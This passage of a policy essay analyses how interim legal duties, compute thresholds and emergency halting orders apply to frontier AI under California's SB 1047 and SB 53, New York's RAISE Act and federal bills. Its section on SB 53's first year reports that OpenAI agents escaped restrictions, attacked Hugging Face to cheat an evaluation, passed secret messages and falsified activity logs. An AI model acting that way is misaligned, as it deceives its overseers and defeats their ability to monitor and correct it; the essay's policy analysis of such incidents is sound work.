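The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) used the same figure, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The bill required a state agency to issue regulations resetting the computing figure by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. If the agency was late, the original definition would apply until it acted. This statutory default resembled the one-pound limit for chemical spills.

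The agency could not change the $100 million floor, which would rise only with inflation and would probably have narrowed the law over time. Suppose a chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as in the EU example, and rents for $2 an hour. Training a model with 10^26 operations then takes about 56 million chip-hours and costs $111 million, just above the floor. If the rent fell to $1, a developer could use up to 1.8 × 10^26 operations without being covered. Cheaper chips would have raised the effective compute threshold, even as better training methods let developers train more capable models with the same compute.

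The bill's main duties needed no regulations. Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. Starting in January 2026, a year before the agency's deadline for writing binding audit rules, developers also had to hire an independent auditor every year. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could compare its safety plan with those of companies with similarly powerful models. EPA relies on industry practice similarly under the general duty clause.

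OpenAI and other large technology companies opposed the bill. Eight members of Congress from California called its concerns "hypothetical" in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". This was a fair criticism of a compute threshold, though the law he signed a year later used the same threshold.

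### The state laws that followed

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who set out a "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The resulting law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. These "frontier developers" must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and they must not mislead the public about catastrophic risks.

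A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must also publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. Only large frontier developers face the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model and hides an incident breaks the law but cannot be fined under this provision.

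The penalty is also much lower than under the vetoed bill. SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53*. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum would have been $10 million.

SB 53's duties apply without implementing regulations. The act required the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to set up a way to receive reports, and the agency's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to an online portal for them. Cal OES may adopt regulations letting companies follow an equivalent federal reporting scheme. But the act does not require any regulator to write detailed safety rules, so its duties are interim only in the loose sense that legislators expect to revise them.

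The arrangement for changing the threshold is weaker than in either earlier version.

| Measure | Test besides 10^26 operations | Who could change the figure | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | None | Commerce, as needed | Revoked in January 2025 |
| SB 1047 | Training cost above $100 million | A state agency every year, with a board's approval | Vetoed in September 2024 |
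| SB 53 | Revenue above $500 million, for most duties | The legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology | In force since January 2026 |

The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. According to FPF, earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change the definitions directly.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) describes the agreed terms. These terms replaced a test based on computing costs with California's $500 million revenue test for developers, though a model still had to use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum fine is $1 million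 for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will supervise companies under the act. The department is known for strictly enforcing its cybersecurity rules for banks.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, a year after the law's other duties.

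### How quickly the threshold ages

Better training methods weaken this threshold, as they do the EU's. If training efficiency improves by a factor of *k* each year, matching the capability of a model that once needed 10^26 operations takes only 10^26 / *k*^*t* operations after *t* years.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for language models to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. That makes *k* roughly 3, with a plausible range from just under 2 to just over 5. The rate may have changed since then.

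| Yearly efficiency gain (*k*) | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^23 |
| 5 | 2 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^23 | 3.2 × 10^22 |

At the middle rate, a developer in October 2026 could have matched a model trained with 10^26 operations during Biden's presidency using about 4% of the computation. The newer model would fall below even the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations.

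Developers keep using more computing power for their best models, so the number of models above the threshold tends to grow. In October 2025, outside analysts estimated that only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. SB 1047 required its agency to keep the definition focused on models that pose a significant risk of causing critical harm, so the agency would have had reason to lower the threshold as dangerous capabilities became cheaper to produce. SB 53 instead calls for a definition that covers models "at the frontier". As the largest training runs grow, that could mean raising the threshold, which would exempt older models that are no safer than before. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks,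 and that this may require another law.

It is too early to say that the 10^26 threshold is locked in as severely as OSHA's frozen limits on workplace air. California's threshold has been in force for less than a year, and the state must review it annually. But the review's advice is not binding, and the spread of the number may discourage change. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that disagreements over definitions and scope have historically been significant obstacles to legislation. Companies also prefer one definition to several, and the first state to move its threshold gives up that consistency, even if its new number is better.

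### Why legislators keep a crude number

SB 53's criteria for reviewing its definitions are a good defence of the compute threshold. The Department of Technology must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A compute threshold does well on the first two. A developer has to plan how many chips to use and for how long, but it can measure a model's capabilities only after at least some training. Outsiders can estimate the compute from the size of a cluster, though not precisely.

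The threshold does not cover smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones, a technique called distillation. The RAISE terms described by National Law Review covered such models if they had similar capabilities. SB 53 does not mention distillation, so a company could release a distilled model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations without publishing the transparency report required for the original.

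The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a revenue test to SB 53 in July 2025 to avoid overburdening start-ups. The threshold was at first $100 million. Most of the duties apply only to companies that meet both the compute and revenue tests, so the revenue test can only narrow the law. It doesn't extend the law to efficient models trained with less than 10^26 operations, and it excludes new developers that have raised billions from investors but have little revenue.

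A spending test would cover that developer. Michigan's House Bill 4668 would apply to any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. The foundation, which favours limited regulation, warns that a dozen different state definitions would burden developers, and suggests that states align theirs with common standards. Spending is also harder than computing for outsiders to check, because companies can choose how to divide shared costs between projects.

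The most direct option is to test what a model can do. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2026 called for a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to identify "covered frontier models", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to define the term. It also asked developers to let the government examine new systems for up to 30 days before sharing them more widely. Such a benchmark could track danger more closely than a compute threshold. But a company can't know before training whether its model will qualify, and people outside government would struggle to check the result of a classified test. These problems matter less while the review is voluntary.

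### The first year of SB 53

The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 was SB 53's hardest test. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models were apparently looking for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a state emergency official said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, such as an injury caused by a model that has escaped control. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.

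In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) analyzed the fourth category and found it uncertain at every step whether the incident qualified. The models had bypassed restrictions, but it was unclear in July whether they had tried to hide it. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to elicit deception, so the exclusion for evaluations arguably did not apply. KQED described that exclusion as covering this kind of test, which seems too broad a reading. The last condition was the hardest to meet, since the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

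Later evidence strengthens the case that the models deceived OpenAI. In late August the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. About 700 agents had joined the attack. It is now hard to see this as anything but deception, but the state could still reasonably conclude that it did not meet the last condition.

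Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack, and its text gives him some support. The bill would have required reports when a model acted on its own without a user's request, or when important controls failed, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the risk had increased, but it would have had one condition to dispute instead of three.

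A regulator could normally settle such doubts by writing a rule, but the Office of Emergency Services has no power to redefine a critical safety incident. The uncertainty will therefore last until the legislature amends the act or a court interprets it. Arnold and Llerena recommend giving an agency narrow rulemaking power to resolve it. They also point out that the current reports contain little detail, since a company must give only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use.

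The published safety frameworks have been somewhat more useful, though most of the largest developers already had one before the law. SB 53 made it an offence for a company to ignore its framework, but each company still writes its own and can weaken it if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger points. Fund managers exploited the same weakness under the SFDR, where the stakes were lower.

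Some companies have nonetheless acted on thresholds they set for themselves. In August, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a critical level of cyber capability, and it paused some internal work on the model until stronger security controls were in place, Fortune reported. OpenAI might have done the same without SB 53.

Nobody can say with confidence how well companies have complied. Before the law took effect, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The Attorney General has since announced an investigation into the OpenAI attack. The Office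 of Emergency Services is due to publish its first anonymised summary of incident reports at the start of 2027, which may at least show whether it has received any reports.

Experts disagree about how much the law should do. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, also supports the approach but argues that California must get more information about serious incidents and build up independent testing. It warns that early choices about whom to cover and how detailed frameworks should be will shape practice for years. Two contributors now have a stake in the system they advised on, since one has joined Anthropic and the other the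 Office of Emergency Services.

### California's proposed standards

OpenAI did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. In August 2026, near the end of the legislative session, it asked California to extend the act to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On 18 September, Newsom issued an executive order that asked for recommendations within two months. According to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed.

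California published the proposals on 18 November. They would replace company-written frameworks with baseline state standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and release, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would report more kinds of incident and maintain verified procedures for shutting down their models. The state could order a shutdown in an emergency, and could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

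These are only recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California laws ordinarily take effect the January after they pass, unless two-thirds of legislators approve an urgency clause. A bill passed in 2027 without that clause would therefore take effect in January 2028, and the state would still have to write its standards.

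Independent testing faces a similar delay. A new law, SB 813, creates a voluntary scheme for state-approved verifiers, but the criteria for approving them are not due until 1 May 2027. Another, AB 1405, will require AI auditors to register with the state from 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. If legislators make testing compulsory before the state has approved enough verifiers, developers could struggle to find one, as some waste-site owners struggled to get insurance in 1985.

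## Choosing a stopgap for frontier AI

Frontier AI differs from chemicals, banks and waste sites in ways that affect which interim duty would suit it. So few companies train the largest models that a regulator could list them on one page, whereas EPA could only guess how many businesses held dangerous chemicals. The models also change faster than rules do. OpenAI was selling GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and had released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November.

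Tests of whether a model is dangerous are still immature, and a new regulator would have to compete with the companies for the people who can run them. Some of the harm may also be permanent, because nobody can recall a model's weights after a thief has copied them.

### How the earlier designs compare

| Design | What suits frontier AI | What does not | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed start date, with a power to exempt | It needs no tests and very little staff | A short-staffed regulator may find it easier to exempt a few large companies than to write rules | Yes, with a cap on the length of every exemption |
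| Duty now, penalties later | Companies get time to learn what their tests can show | Several new models can appear in a year without penalties, and a later fine cannot undo permanent harm | Paperwork only, for a few months |
| Statutory default | A company can check a compute threshold before it starts training | The number ages quickly as training methods improve | Yes, if the regulator can move it both ways |
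| Hammer | The companies hold the best evidence and have the influence to get a regulator staffed | Without good tests, a rushed regulator may write a weak rule to avoid a ban | A mild version, such as a default audit |
| Provisional permission | The regulator can list every company and model | The newest model may be the most dangerous, and this design would let it continue | Models already on sale |
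| Broad duty of care | It covers dangers that nobody has thought to test for | AI developers have little settled practice to define "reasonable", and courts usually act after the harm | A backstop |
| Good-faith compliance | It allows for honest disagreement about tests | Each company would start by judging its own reading | Until a fixed date, with outside audits |
| Pause until rules exist | It can prevent irreversible harm, and few companies need watching | Nobody can yet say which test result should end it | A particular model, in an emergency |

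The table's verdict on pauses is the most contestable. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely within a few years could reasonably accept a long halt, because the main downside would be delayed benefits. But the regulator would have to write the rules that ended the pause, and it would still have immature tests and too few staff. A pause is much easier to manage when it covers one model and has an expiry date.

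### The FRONTIER Act when its rules are late

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support it. A successor, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), followed on 23 July, according to LegiScan.

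The July text covers any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. A developer counts as "large", and has more duties, if it also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Because both of these tiers require revenue as well as spending, a laboratory that had raised and spent billions but sold nothing would have only the basic duties.

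A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, covering the minimum contents of safety frameworks, the licensing of independent verifiers, and what counts as a substantial change to a model or a framework. The usual comment period and White House review can take 150 of those days, which leaves a month to draft the rules and read the comments. The average rule takes 511 days, so these will probably be late.

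The bill sets no general start date, so any provision without its own date would take effect on enactment.

| Provision in the July text | Start | If Commerce never writes its rules |
|---|---|---|
| States lose the power to impose their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers | Day 0 | In force |
| Transparency report with each new model | Day 0 | Binds |
| Report to law enforcement within 24 hours if an incident threatens lives | Day 0 | Binds |
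| Emergency orders against a model | Day 0 | Available |
| Incident report to Commerce within 72 hours | When Commerce opens a reporting channel, due by day 180 | Companies have nowhere to report |
| Published safety framework, for large developers | Day 365 | Binds, using the bill's own list of contents |
| Yearly audit of whether a large developer followed its framework | Day 365 | Binds, with an auditor the company chooses |
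| Assessment of whether a very large developer's safeguards are adequate | One year after Commerce first licenses a verifier with spare capacity | Never starts |
| Enforcement by state attorneys general | When they opt in under Commerce's regulations | Probably never starts |

For a year, the first row could make the bill worse than no law. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of the ban on state duties. If the ban displaced those laws on day 0, a large developer would have no legal duty to publish and follow a safety framework until day 365. States could argue that their existing laws survive because the bill bars only "new substantive obligations", but the sponsors plainly meant to displace those laws.

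Section 4 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework, and lists what the framework must cover, so a court applying the whether-or-how test would very likely hold that the duty binds without regulations. Once regulations were issued, however, a company could argue that it may ignore them. The sponsors' summary describes frameworks as conforming to the minimum requirements in the regulations, but section 4 doesn't mention the regulations, and its penalty of up to $1 million a day covers only breaches of section 4.

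The verifier duty has the opposite problem, because it depends entirely on Commerce granting a licence. Suppose Commerce proposes its licensing rule on day 90, takes the average 511 days to finish it, and licenses the first verifier 90 days later. The very large developers would have to hire a verifier by day 1,056, nearly three years after enactment. Since Commerce would face no automatic consequence for missing its deadline, it could postpone the duty indefinitely.

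The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even though the bill requires the Under Secretary to consider advances in "algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are mainly a reason to lower the threshold. At the rate Epoch AI estimated, the computing needed for a given capability would fall to an eighth by the first two-yearly review. The Under Secretary could then conclude that the threshold should be 1.25 × 10^25 but have no power to lower it.

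The drafters also made a cross-referencing error that affects the whole bill. Section 2 numbers its definitions from 1 to 22, but other provisions cite them by letter. For example, a frontier developer is a company whose computing power meets the specification in "subsection (l)", which does not exist. The intended meaning is easy to work out, because *l* is the twelfth letter of the alphabet and definition 12 contains the compute threshold. The other five letters cited this way also match, so someone evidently renumbered the list without updating the references.

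A court would probably correct this error, but a company facing a daily fine of $1 million would have a strong reason to dispute it. The published text also gives the threshold as 10 × 26, or 260 operations, while the sponsors' summary gives 10^26. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, had already found similar errors in the June draft, including a citation to an executive order revoked in January 2025.

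The new office would have to fix such problems with few resources. Another LessWrong essay, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, criticises the bill for creating the Under Secretary's post in a single line of the definitions. The June draft included $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The July text provides only fees to cover the cost of registering companies.

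### The bills that followed

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Two days after that report, a coalition of advocacy groups sent the Senate a letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), asking for mandatory standards written by the government, compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed.

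Legislators have since moved towards the coalition on state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three main proposals as of early December and found that none would override stronger state laws. One of them, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte has not joined, sets no binding federal safety standards, but it removes the worst feature of the July text by leaving state laws alone. If federal rules came late, companies would still have to obey California's SB 53.

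The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and CAISI could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. In her office's statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

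The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once under the SAFE AI Act, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the bill's biggest problem. It would also weaken the halting orders, because the Secretary can only stop a dangerous model after learning about it, and companies might have no federal duty to report incidents for the first 18 months. During that time, the Secretary would depend on state reports, voluntary disclosure and journalists.

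Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a company released an advanced model. The effect of a delay by the regulator would depend on how the law treated undecided applications. If companies had to wait for a decision, each new model would be held back until the regulator acted. If approval became automatic after a fixed period, a dangerous model could be approved because the regulator had not acted in time.

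Approval is more feasible for frontier AI than for waste sites because fewer companies are involved. If ten companies each submitted three models a year, and eight evaluators spent six weeks on each model, the work would take 1,440 person-weeks, or about 31 full-time staff. The EU's AI Office already has 40 people working on AI safety. It is harder to decide what result a model must achieve to pass.

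Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a simpler condition in 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would bar anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without taking part in a federal testing programme, which avoids the question of a passing score. But read literally, the bill would ban every release until officials set up the programme. A court might doubt that Congress meant to impose a condition no company could meet. The bill could avoid this dispute by accepting a written offer to take part, together with access to the model on request.

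According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House has in effect been approving advanced models before release without waiting for any of these bills, and it gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. These arrangements started quickly but may not last, since a president can drop them as easily as President Trump dropped his predecessor's reporting duty. Any bill the present Congress has not passed will lapse in early January 2027, and sponsors can correct their bills when they reintroduce them.

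### Emergency halting orders

A halting order suits a regulator that has not yet issued its rules, because the order requires evidence about only one model and does not depend on a general rule. Several proposals include one. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill by Representative Ted Lieu that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. The July FRONTIER text contains a much more detailed procedure.

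Under that text, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk would have to be present or impending, and the possible harm as large as under SB 53. If the Secretary had published methods for assessing the risk, a final order would need a technical assessment using them. Otherwise, the Secretary could act without one. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison.

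The order would also cover later models trained largely on the outputs of the suspended one, so a company could not evade it through distillation. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary before acting. If that post were still vacant, a company could challenge the order on that ground. The Secretary could avoid this problem by appointing the Under Secretary on the first day.

The timetable would be tight. The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days. A company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If the company applied on day 10, the decision would be due on day 40, leaving five days to issue a final order before the provisional order expires.

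If the decision came on day 46, the provisional order would already have ended. The Secretary could issue a final order only while a provisional one was in force, and could not repeat the provisional order unless the facts were materially different. A six-day delay at the hearing could therefore put a dangerous model back into use. A better provision would extend the provisional order until the decision, but by at most perhaps 30 days, so that officials could not drag out the hearing.

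Companies also have reason to worry about the power. For those 45 days they could challenge the order in court only on constitutional grounds, so a government could use the power against a company it disliked. The hearing, the written reasons and the expiry dates provide some protection. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That protects companies from improvised orders but leaves no fallback if a court strikes the section down.

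The power would not have clearly covered the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack did so little harm. The reporting duty would have been easier to apply, because the July text treats "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident even if no harm follows, whereas SB 53 requires that it cause death or injury. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack to Commerce within 72 hours if Commerce had opened its reporting channel.

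### What an 18-month wait could cost

Eighteen months (about 548 days) is a realistic allowance for writing rules, since a regulator working at the average pace could finish on time if it proposed its rules within five weeks. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act on 1 July 2027, most of it would take effect on 1 January 2029. The table gives estimates of how much AI might change in that time if recent trends continued.

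| Trend | Recent rate | Change over 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks | About 14 points a year since September 2024, by its September 2026 estimate | 21 points |
| Computing needed to match a given model | Halves about every eight months, by Epoch AI's 2024 estimate | Falls by a factor of 4.8, so a model that needed 10^26 operations needs 2.1 × 10^25 |
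| OpenAI's main releases | About four months from GPT-5.6 Sol being on sale to GPT-6.2 Astra | Four or five releases |

The record on Epoch's index rose by five points in November 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook GPT-6 Astra. An 18-month wait would allow roughly four more increases of that size. The index measures general ability, and nobody knows how to convert its points into a probability of disaster.

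Suppose the chance of a catastrophe starts at 1% a year and doubles every year. The total risk over *T* years is then approximately 1% × (2^*T* – 1) / ln 2, which comes to 2.6% over 18 months. Shortening the wait from 18 months to 12 would remove 45% of that uncovered risk.

Suppose also that an interim duty would cut the risk by a tenth, or about 0.26 percentage points, and that ten companies would each spend $5 million complying during the gap. The duty would then be worth its $50 million cost if a catastrophe would do more than about $19 billion of damage. That is far above the bills' $1 billion threshold for a catastrophic event, but far below the cost of a severe pandemic. Someone who thinks AI could plausibly cause a pandemic should readily accept the cost of the duty, while someone who expects only billion-dollar accidents could reasonably prefer to wait for the regulations.

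### The case for waiting

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a strong practical argument against starting every duty at once. It argues that OpenAI's blueprint for federal legislation lists its duties as if they could all start together, when many depend on earlier steps that the blueprint leaves out. Severe-risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports and third-party audits all depend on methods that do not yet exist. A company required to pass a test that nobody has designed would have to design its own, and would probably make it easy.

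Supporters of licensed verifiers also cite the lack of tests. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, favours private verifiers over government testing on the ground that "the tests don't exist yet". The Foundation for American Innovation expects verifiers to compete on the quality of their work, because a poor verifier would lose customers or its licence. It also wants the government to build its own capacity to measure models.

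Competition among verifiers could improve the tests, but a company may prefer a lenient verifier. The July text would further weaken verifiers' incentive to be careful by protecting licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim proved wilful misconduct. Commerce could still revoke a careless verifier's licence, but it would need staff able to recognise careless work.

Early definitions can also mislead, and the FRONTIER Act's drafting history supports this objection. The June draft's definition of a critical safety incident left out models that deceive their developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and its definition of catastrophic risk did not require the harm to come from a single incident. Seven weeks later, the July text had reversed both choices and cut the deadline for reporting an incident from 15 days to 72 hours, as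 the LessWrong essay *Congress moves at tech pace* notes. If Congress had enacted the June draft, changing those terms would have required another act.

The remaining objection is that early rules entrench large companies. A $5 million compliance cost is 0.5% of a $1 billion budget but 5% of a $100 million one. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents the FRONTIER Act as focused on the largest developers, and the bill's spending test exempts smaller ones. Larger companies could still gain influence because the bill requires frameworks to draw on widely accepted industry practice, which those companies do much to shape.

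These objections are much stronger against some duties than others. Before anyone has agreed on a test, a company can tell the government that it is training a large model, report that it lost control of one, or follow its own published promises. Duties that depend on a passing score should wait for a credible test. The objection that definitions go out of date is a reason to let the regulator correct them, and the objection about large companies is a reason to keep the early duties cheap to comply with.

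### A model clause

The following draft applies this approach. It leaves emergency orders to a separate section, since they need a hearing procedure of their own.

1. A company that trains a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 operations shall notify the Secretary of Commerce within 14 days of starting, or within 14 days of enactment if it started earlier. It shall report within 72 hours any event in which a model acts outside the company's control or someone takes a model's weights without permission, whether or not harm results. The 72 hours run from when the company knew or should have known of the event. An email or letter is enough until the Secretary provides another method.
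2. Within 60 days of that notice, the company shall publish a framework stating which dangerous abilities it tests for, which results would make it restrict or stop using a model, and who decides. It shall follow the framework, including for models it uses only internally. A change that weakens the framework takes effect 30 days after the company publishes the change and its reasons.
3. The Secretary shall issue audit rules within 12 months. If the Secretary has not done so, the company shall, within a further 90 days and every year after that, publish an independent auditor's report on whether it followed its framework. This duty ends when the Secretary's rules take effect.
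4. The Secretary may by regulation raise or lower the threshold in paragraph 1, by no more than a factor of five in a year, so that it covers models capable of contributing to mass casualties. The Secretary shall publish a decision on the threshold every year.
5. Paragraphs 1 to 4 expire four years after enactment, but companies remain liable for earlier breaches. The Attorney General or any state attorney general may seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of a breach. Stronger state laws remain in force.

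A company already training a covered model on the day of enactment would have to notify the Secretary by day 14 and publish its framework by day 74. If the Secretary's rules were late, the first audit report would be due on day 455, about three months before most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect. The clause has no revenue test because training a model with 10^26 operations costs roughly $100 million, and a company that can pay for that can also afford to prepare a notice.

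### Where the clause could fail

The duty to report incidents could produce too many reports. Software agents often do things their users did not intend, and a cautious company might report every one. A small office could then miss the serious cases. The Secretary could publish examples of events too minor to report, but until then a company that relied on its own judgement would risk a penalty. Companies could also report too few incidents, because agents can hide what they did. The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified parts of their activity logs. The words "should have known" give companies a reason to monitor their models, although a court would have to decide how much monitoring is reasonable.

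The framework duty is the weakest part of the clause because a company can reduce its exposure to fines by promising less. A company that promises to stop at a certain danger point could pay $1 million a day for breaking that promise. Some developers have already weakened their voluntary promises, and the clause would lead cautious lawyers to recommend weakening them further. The 30-day wait lets outsiders object to a change but not stop it. Setting a minimum would require later rules from the Secretary, but the clause authorizes rules only on audits and the threshold. Adding the power to set a minimum would help, provided paragraph 2 clearly bound companies in the meantime. Companies might also challenge the publication duty as compelled speech under the First Amendment.

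The default audit might put little pressure on anyone. If it cost a company less than complying with the finished rules, the company would gain from delay, like the warehouse owner whose default was a basic written plan. A more expensive audit would remove that gain, but it would require auditors who may not exist yet. Congress could also ban new releases until the auditor had reported, but a shortage of auditors would then pause releases across the industry, so the milder version seems better for the first few years. Either audit would check only whether a company kept its own promises, so a company with a poor framework could pass.

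A Secretary could misuse the power to move the threshold in either direction. One hostile to the law could raise it fivefold each year, reaching 2.5 × 10^27 after two years and exempting most companies. A zealous Secretary could lower it to 4 × 10^24 in the same time and cover companies that pose little danger. The stated purpose, the yearly limit and the chance of a lawsuit would restrain both, but proving that a threshold misses dangerous models would again require good tests. Even a well-meaning Secretary would act too late in some cases. If a company trained an efficient and dangerous model with 3 × 10^25 operations tomorrow, the clause would not cover it until the Secretary had finished a regulation lowering the threshold.

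Congress must also decide which provisions should expire. The June 2026 draft would have banned state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), so the states would have regained their powers if Congress did nothing. The ban in the July text had no end date. The model clause leaves state law alone and puts the expiry date on the federal duties, so an old definition can't survive just because nobody changes it.

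But companies opposed to the duties could wait for them to lapse. Four years should be long enough for most replacement rules, since three quarters of federal rules are finished within about 41 months of being proposed, but some would still miss the deadline. Congress could reduce the risk by letting the Secretary extend the clause once, for a year, if a proposed replacement were already out for comment. It would have to forbid a second extension to prevent repeated renewals like those the CFTC gave its temporary relief for swaps.
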